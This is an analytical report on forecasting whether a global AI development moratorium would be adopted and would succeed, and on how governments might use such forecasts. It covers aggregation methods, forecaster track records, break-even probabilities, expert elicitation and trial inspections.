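The last column shows the weakness of the geometric method. One person who multiplies ten probabilities without considering how they are correlated can pull the group's estimate down to 0.4%. The median is the safest default for this question because there are overconfident people at both ends, but readers should see the four forecasts as well.

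Averaging forecasts one step at a time can produce an overall probability that no forecaster holds. Suppose one forecaster gives adoption of a moratorium a 40% chance and success after adoption a 10% chance, and another gives 10% and 40%. Both put the overall chance of success at 4%, but averaging each step first gives 25% × 25%, or about 6.3%. Multiplying each forecaster's probabilities together before averaging avoids this.

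No method of averaging can cancel an error that all the forecasters share, such as one caused by the question's wording or an outdated picture of AI.

### How accurate forecasters have been

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about two decades of predictions by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. People who explained most things by one big idea did worse than people who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Accuracy also fell the further ahead the experts predicted, and Tetlock later wrote that their forecasts approached chance about five years out.

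Superforecasters do better, but they were identified by their accuracy on questions that resolved within about two years. A moratorium market that runs to the end of 2033 is well outside that range.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams from June to October 2022 to estimate risks to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates, and suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they wouldn't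 face embarrassment if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong.

The experts were an unusual group, which complicates the comparison. Readers of the announcement noted that 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, allowing a first check of the forecasters' accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but as individuals they did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical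 individual, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For a global moratorium, the rule's answer is always "no", which has been correct so far. A forecaster who has said 2% every year since 2023 would also have an excellent score, but it would not be evidence of insight.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. The questions covered three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to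 be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

The pattern has continued. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of them, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.

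A second case is harder to explain away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions, made in April and May, of the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR already reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

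These misses make older moratorium forecasts less reliable, but they don't show whether those forecasts were too high or too low. Faster progress brings alarming incidents sooner, which should make governments more willing to act, but it also leaves them less time. A forecast from 2023 or 2024 probably assumed slower AI progress than has occurred, so its estimate may be out of date even if its reasoning is still useful.

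### A question that resolves only once

If no global moratorium happens, the result will barely separate a forecaster who said 5% from one who said 10%, just as the laboratory question barely separated Metaculus from Manifold. If one does happen, the evidence will favour the higher forecast by two to one, but a lucky guess could easily produce that. A researcher would need about 150 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that events a forecaster put at 5% happen 10% of the time.

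There will not be 150 global moratoria on AI on which to test forecasters. Researchers could pool the question with others, but they would have to decide which ones resemble it, and the small number of past treaties and halts shows how much depends on that choice. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP asked its panel how likely a major government is to restrict the release of an AI model, which is closer to a moratorium than most questions. Forecasting this well would be some evidence of skill at forecasting a moratorium, though one government can restrict one product much more easily than rivals can agree to stop.

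A good record on short-range questions may not help much in settling disagreements about long-term risk. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about that risk.

The tournament's organisers also tried to reward accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades by scoring people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and in both groups those with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If the method were used for forecasts about a moratorium, it might mostly reward people for knowing the views of others in their circle.

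## Using the estimates in policy decisions

Governments will have to decide whether to attempt a moratorium long before anyone can show which forecasters are good at predicting one. Some critics would rather they decided without the forecasts. The best-known argument of this kind is about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, rather than the chance that a moratorium will succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called such extinction estimates highly misleading. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when public figures were giving competing estimates in the press.

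### The case against the numbers

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction caused by AI. Insurers can count car accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they include, but there is no record of AI takeovers to count. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of rare large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones because they can model how frequency falls with size. There is no equivalent theory of how AI systems escape control.

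That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart by their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

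Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about what governments might do with the probability estimates. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a typical calculation in which reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives on average. With stakes that large, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development, so a small error in a guess could determine whether governments do it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's unexplained estimate doesn't provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

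### How much of this applies to a moratorium

Estimates of whether states will adopt a moratorium are better supported than estimates of extinction risk, because there are past treaties and halts to count. The seven international attempts gave a success rate of 14% on the strict standard and 43% on the generous one. That threefold spread is wide, but some extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have proved invaluable for forecasting geopolitical events. The trillion forecasts they mention aren't needed here, because most estimates of a moratorium lie between 5% and 40%, a range in which about 150 resolved questions would separate a good forecaster from a poor one. Questions about AI regulation and diplomacy resolve every year.

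Risk reduction, the last of the four steps, is much more vulnerable to the critique. All of it applies here, because how far a moratorium lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on what that chance was to begin with. A government could have a credible forecast that the United States and China will sign, but only a guess at how much that would reduce the risk.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Small disasters can be counted, and they might help forecasters estimate the risk of large ones, as small asteroids do. The comparison is limited because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a software failure that kills a thousand people may have little in common with an AI takeover.

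### A decision implies a probability

Governments that don't put a number on a moratorium's chance of success still rely on a judgement about it when they decide whether to support one. Friedman (2019) points out in *War and Chance*, a study of uncertainty in foreign policy, that nobody can coherently support a policy without believing it is likely enough to succeed for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. The same goes for opposing one. A minister who calls a moratorium unrealistic has judged its chances too low to justify it, and others can't check that judgement unless the minister states it.

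Vague words also cause trouble, because people interpret them differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps, and apparently Kennedy, took it to mean that the plan should work. "Feasible" and "non-starter", which people often use about a moratorium, are just as open to different interpretations.

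Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that percentages carry more information than phrases like "fairly unlikely" because there are many more of them, and that giving one doesn't amount to a claim of expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle but object to using these particular forecasts in public policy, partly because officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because she gave AI doom only a 15% chance. Friedman has more systematic evidence on the other side. In survey experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, explicit probabilities made participants more cautious about risking lives, and small differences in the numbers affected their choices.

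One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They come closest to answering in a footnote, which puts the burden of evidence on those who call for policies that restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it favours doing nothing when evidence is missing. But it is awkward to apply to a danger that a few companies might impose on everybody else, and it doesn't support their own forecast.

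### The break-even probability

Instead of asking how likely a moratorium is to succeed, a government can ask how likely it would have to be. Let N be the risk of catastrophe if nobody attempts a moratorium, S the risk if an attempt succeeds, F the risk if it fails, and p the chance of success. Attempting one lowers the risk when

p × S + (1 − p) × F < N

which rearranges to

p > (F − N) ÷ (F − S)

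The right-hand side, the break-even probability, is the harm that a failed attempt adds divided by the difference in harm between a failed attempt and a successful one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% with no attempt, 8% if an attempt succeeds and 22% if it fails. The break-even chance of success is then (22 − 20) ÷ (22 − 8), or about 14%. If failure would raise the risk to 26%, the break-even is 6 ÷ 18, or about 33%. If failure would leave the risk at 20%, any chance of success is enough to lower the expected risk.

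A four-point change in F, the loss if a moratorium fails, therefore changes the answer as much as most disagreements between forecasters do. Yet forecasters have put a lot of work into estimating p and hardly any into estimating F.

The break-even also stays the same if all three risks shrink in proportion, so someone who thinks they are 2%, 0.8% and 2.2% also gets 14%. Two people who disagree tenfold about the danger of AI can agree on the odds of success a moratorium needs, as long as they agree on the proportion by which it would change the danger. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but only if the calculation leaves out a moratorium's other downsides.

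### Which probability to compare with it

The p in the formula is the chance of success if governments attempt a moratorium. Market prices also include the chance that nobody tries. In early 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an international pause being in effect at the start of 2028 at 5%. If they thought there was a 10% chance of a serious attempt, that price implied a 50% chance of success given an attempt. A government that decided not to try because of the 5% would be treating its own reluctance, which lowers the price, as evidence that an attempt would fail.

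Alexander's 15% is the published estimate closest to the form a policy decision needs, because it assumes that the United States wants a pause and approaches China. It is close to the invented 14% only by coincidence. It covers the chance of reaching a well-designed deal, but not whether the deal would work.

A moratorium can also fail in different ways, and some do more harm than others. Talks might go nowhere, or states might adopt a moratorium that then collapses. If failed talks add no risk, opening negotiations is worthwhile whenever the chance that an adopted moratorium works is above the break-even, however unlikely adoption is. The platforms mostly forecast adoption, which on this reasoning is the least useful number for a government considering talks. The past treaties are more useful here because they give a success rate after adoption, which is 20% on the strict count and 60% on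 the generous one.

The invented forecaster from the start of this report gave adoption 25% and success after adoption 24%, for an overall 6%. If a collapsed moratorium means a 22% risk, the attempt brings the overall risk to

0.06 × 8% + 0.19 × 22% + 0.75 × 20% = 19.7%

which is slightly better than the 20% from doing nothing. If a collapsed moratorium means a 26% risk, the total is 20.4%, slightly worse. By Gowers's arithmetic, the first attempt saves about 28 million lives on average and the second costs about 34 million. Both figures come from a guess about what failure does, and nobody has data on that. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to fear this kind of calculation when people quote only its final line.

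Failed talks still use up leaders' attention, and a rejected proposal may be harder to revive after an incident that would otherwise have made governments receptive.

### What a failed attempt would cost

People who oppose a moratorium because it would fail usually have a partial one in mind, which would restrain careful developers while others kept racing. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign and then cheat. Amodei similarly worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Gan's simulation partly supports them, since a rule that slowed only the leading country's companies raised the global danger from 80% to 97%.

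The historical record is mixed. The germ weapons ban restrained the United States and Britain but not the Soviet Union, the outcome the critics describe. The nuclear test moratorium ended in a burst of tests, but the talks held during it led to the 1963 treaty, so it is unclear whether the failed moratorium did harm overall.

A failed moratorium might even leave the world safer than no attempt. Governments would have trained inspectors and registered chips, and researchers might have had a few extra years to work on safety. If that brought F below N, the break-even would be negative and an attempt would be worthwhile at any odds of success. I doubt many critics would accept that a treaty one side had secretly broken could leave the world safer, but it is plausible for one that expired.

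Treaty drafters can also change F. A clause that suspends all limits until the United States and China have both ratified, and inspectors are in place, would turn some collapsed moratoria into failed talks, which do much less harm. A right to withdraw quickly when inspectors find cheating would limit the damage from the other collapses. Both lower the break-even without changing anyone's forecast, but they also have drawbacks. For example, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't enter into force until a list of named states has ratified it, and thirty years later some still haven't.

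### What a successful one would cost

Other opponents worry more about a moratorium that works, because it would delay new medicines and economic growth, possibly by a lot. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that once AI can do all work better than people, output could eventually grow by 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as it has historically.

The two economists ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for that growth. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to build such AI at all, because people benefit less and less from additional wealth and, in the main version of the model, their well-being has a ceiling. The gain from growth is therefore limited, while extinction loses everything. Without a ceiling, enough wealth can outweigh the risk, although the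 planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it. The planner has no rivals and is deciding whether to build the technology, whereas a real moratorium would postpone it and would have to survive competition. So the model is better evidence about how much safety is worth than about whether a moratorium is the way to get it.

To include these harms in the break-even, a government has to express them in the same units as the risk. About 60 million people die every year, so a moratorium that delayed a cure for every cause of death by four years would result in about 240 million deaths. By Gowers's arithmetic, that equals about three percentage points of extinction risk. Adding three points to S raises the break-even from 14% to 18%.

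| Invented assumptions (20% risk with no attempt, 8% after success) | Break-even |
|---|---|
| Failure adds no risk | Any chance is enough |
| Failure raises the risk to 22% | 14% |
| Same, and success costs the equivalent of 3 points | 18% |
| Same, and success costs the equivalent of 12 points | 100% |
| Failure raises the risk to 26%, and success has no other cost | 33% |

The absolute level of risk now matters again. For someone who puts the risk at 2% with no attempt and 0.8% after a successful one, success lowers it by only 1.2 points, so losses equivalent to three points of risk would rule out a moratorium however likely it is to succeed. Disagreement about how much those losses matter is therefore partly the earlier disagreement about extinction risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can resolve. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will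 consider the delay trivial by comparison, reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

A successful moratorium carries more risk if it is hard to end, as Germany's temporary halt to nuclear power turned out to be. For a rough sense of scale, Alexander's numbers for the non-AI dangers of a 30-year pause, which he calls fake, add up to about a 14% chance that humanity destroys itself. If the AI that people would otherwise have built would remove those dangers, a 30-year moratorium that cut AI risk to 8% would still leave a total risk of about 21%, which is worse than not trying. A five-year moratorium with the same yearly non-AI risk would leave a total of about 10%, and its break-even would be about 17%.

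A fixed end date would limit this cost, but the halt might then expire before researchers had solved the problem it was meant to give them time to solve. Scher and colleagues prefer to end their proposed halt when certain conditions hold, which makes ending too early less likely but sets no fixed limit on the cost.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't the effect of a policy

Filling in N, S and F from published forecasts is difficult. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance, under each of two scenarios, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

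| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These median expert forecasts do not show that a moratorium which kept progress slow would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%, because they compare two kinds of world that may differ in more than speed. Progress could be slow because powerful AI turns out to be very hard to build, in which case nobody is close to building something dangerous. Under a moratorium, progress would be slow because governments forbade it, while chips and algorithms for going faster still existed. Someone could cheat, and the race could resume as soon as the agreement ended.

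Suppose that in 80% of the slow worlds the technology is hard and the risk is 1%, and that in the other 20% governments are holding it back and the risk is 6%. The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, which matches the published forecast. A moratorium would then cut the risk from 10% to 6%, half the reduction the table suggests. These shares are invented, and the table could instead understate the benefit of a moratorium. Some forecasters expected alarming events to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could reach that scale, so their 10% may already assume considerable government action. Without any action, the risk in the rapid world might be higher.

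A survey could get closer to a moratorium's effect on risk by asking experts to imagine that a lottery decides whether governments impose one in 2028, and to estimate the risk under each outcome. The lottery makes the two worlds otherwise alike, so the difference between the estimates would reflect the moratorium itself, though experts will still struggle to imagine the scenario.

### Asking experts properly

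Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity within the experts' own field. Most of what people say on podcasts about a moratorium does not meet this definition. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research.

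Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that expert judgements can be a valuable addition to other evidence. He discusses issues including overconfidence, the choice of experts, the inadequacy of purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty, and the need to test and refine questions before using them. He also distinguishes topics on which experts have knowledge that supports predictions from topics on which nobody does.

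That distinction suggests splitting the question into steps for different experts. Arms control negotiators know something about whether states sign agreements, and chip engineers and inspectors know about detecting violations. It is doubtful that anyone can predict how much a moratorium would lower the risk of extinction, so an elicitation might leave that step as a range supplied by the government. Each group should also be told what the earlier steps assume, so that inspectors, for example, estimate compliance on the assumption that governments have just signed.

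The choice of experts matters less if their answers can be checked. Roger Cooke's Classical Model checks experts with test questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. Each expert gives a range for every test question. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer as often as they claim, and those who do badly may get none. For example, if an expert gives ten ranges, is 90% sure of each, and five of the true answers fall outside, that expert should get little weight in the group's final estimate, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1 time in 600.

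Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say the model played a key role in supporting decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and note its use in public health and aviation safety. Researchers have also tested it on 33 professional studies from after 2006.

For a moratorium, the organisers could ask how long a dozen named treaties took to enter into force, or what share of a year's planned inspections took place under an existing agreement, without having to wait for the questions to resolve. They could also use slower questions, such as whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Skill at such questions should carry over reasonably well to forecasting adoption and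 compliance, but hardly at all to forecasting a moratorium's effect on extinction.

### Ranges, and choices that hold up across them

When President Obama asked in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, his advisers' probability estimates ranged from 30% to 95%. Obama reportedly said at the time that the debate had brought "not more certainty but more confusion". According to Friedman, the participants didn't know how to resolve their disagreement. They may not have needed to, because if the raid was worth ordering at 30%, it was also worth ordering at any higher estimate.

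A government considering a moratorium can compare a range of estimates, such as 5% to 40%, with its break-even probability, the lowest chance of success that would justify trying. If the break-even is 3% or 50%, the forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because every estimate falls on the same side of it. If the break-even is 14%, the disagreement matters a great deal and is worth paying to narrow.

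A range also shows the confidence behind an estimate, which a single number hides. Friedman separates a probability from the confidence behind it. Most people would give 50% to a coin toss and might also give 50% to an election they hadn't followed, but they would expect to change only the second estimate after reading the news. An estimate for a moratorium is more like the election estimate. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter post, treats existential threats as uncertainty in the strict sense, with no past cases from which to build a distribution. It accepts percentages as long as readers take them as degrees of confidence rather than lottery odds.

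Decision theorists call uncertainty "deep" when people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. One response is a rule that uses no probabilities, such as choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With risks of 20% without an attempt, 8% if an attempt succeeds and 22% if it fails, a government that doesn't try could regret it by up to 12 percentage points, and one that tries could regret it by up to 2. The rule therefore favours trying. But it does so whenever the break-even probability is below 50%, which is how a government would choose if it gave success an even chance, and an even chance looks far too optimistic.

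Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A list of chips in large data centres, protection for whistleblowers and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would probably pass both tests, since each has some use for export controls, worker safety or crisis management even if superintelligence never arrives. A binding halt fails the first test because it would cost a lot if the danger is negligible. A government that adopts only policies that pass both tests has therefore decided against a moratorium, at least for now, and should acknowledge that.

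The details of a policy can matter more than its odds. Harford recounts how planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form that power would take. Even a perfect forecast could have left them unprepared for laptops. Similarly, an accurate estimate of 20% for "a moratorium" would not help a government decide whether to limit training runs, chip production or research.

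### Cheap steps that would change the estimate

Suppose a government gives a moratorium a 10% chance of success, below its break-even of 14%, so it decides against an attempt. It could first run a trial of the inspections. Say there is a 25% chance that the trial goes well, which would raise the odds of success to 34%, and a 75% chance that it goes badly, which would lower them to 2%. These average out at the original 10%. After a good trial the government makes the attempt, and the risk is 22% − 0.34 × 14%, or about 17.2%. After a bad one it does nothing, and the risk stays at 20%. The average is

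0.25 × 17.2% + 0.75 × 20% = 19.3%

so the trial is worth 0.7 points of risk before anyone has agreed to halt anything. An immediate attempt would have raised the risk to 20.6%. The value comes entirely from the chance of changing the decision. If even a good trial raised the odds only to 12%, the government would never make the attempt and the trial would be worth nothing.

Evidence about inspections is much easier to get than evidence about extinction. People can test inspections now, but waiting for evidence about extinction is not promising, since even the answer to one of the best short-run questions in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* would barely narrow the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

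In a trial, the United States and China might each open a few data centres to the other's inspectors, and the hosts would secretly stage 20 violations, such as hidden chips or a disguised training run. If the inspectors found 12, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 36% to 81%, which is above the 32% at which cheating stops being worthwhile in Gan's main example. The test would be somewhat artificial, since hosts may hide staged violations less well than a cheating government would hide real ones. But it would give a measured detection rate instead of a guess, and the first round could take place between allies if Beijing refused. The main obstacle, as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed, is that hosts want to keep the most useful evidence to themselves.

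### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of whether a moratorium will succeed might affect the outcome. If officials, donors and voters hear that a moratorium is impossible, they are less likely to put effort into it, which makes it more likely to fail. If they hear that other governments are close to agreement, they may join in.

Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two equal states shows how this could work. If each state dislikes an uncontrolled superintelligence three times as much as it would like to win, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and a state does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause. A credible report that raised both governments' estimates from 45% to 55% would therefore move them from racing to pausing, even if nothing else changed. Governments rely on intelligence agencies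 for such judgements far more than on prediction markets, so a published forecast probably affects legislators and the public much more than it affects governments, though nobody has measured either effect.

Publishing a forecast can also make it less accurate. Supporters may stop campaigning for a moratorium if they hear that it is nearly certain, or campaign harder if they hear that it is unlikely. Catastrophe forecasts have the same problem. A reader quoted in the discussion of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or curb the technology, in which case their low estimates are no argument against doing so. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid. The chance that it hits the Earth may be close to zero because people would deflect it, and cancelling the deflection for that reason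 would bring the danger back.

Forecasters who know their numbers can influence events have a reason to distort them. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses and that our desires affect them. Without lying, a campaigner may round up the odds of a moratorium to keep supporters hopeful, and a chief executive who wants to keep building may call one infeasible. A forecast deserves more weight when it goes against its author's interests, as when people who signed the 2023 pause letter doubt that a moratorium will succeed.

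Publishing forecasts in pairs would weaken the feedback. A platform could ask for the chance of a working moratorium if the United States formally proposes one to China by a given date, and for the chance if it doesn't. A low overall figure would then no longer seem to show that trying is futile, and officials in Washington could see how much of it came from forecasters expecting them not to act. They would still have to discount the gap between the two forecasts, because a president who made such a proposal would probably be responding to some alarming event that had also frightened Beijing.
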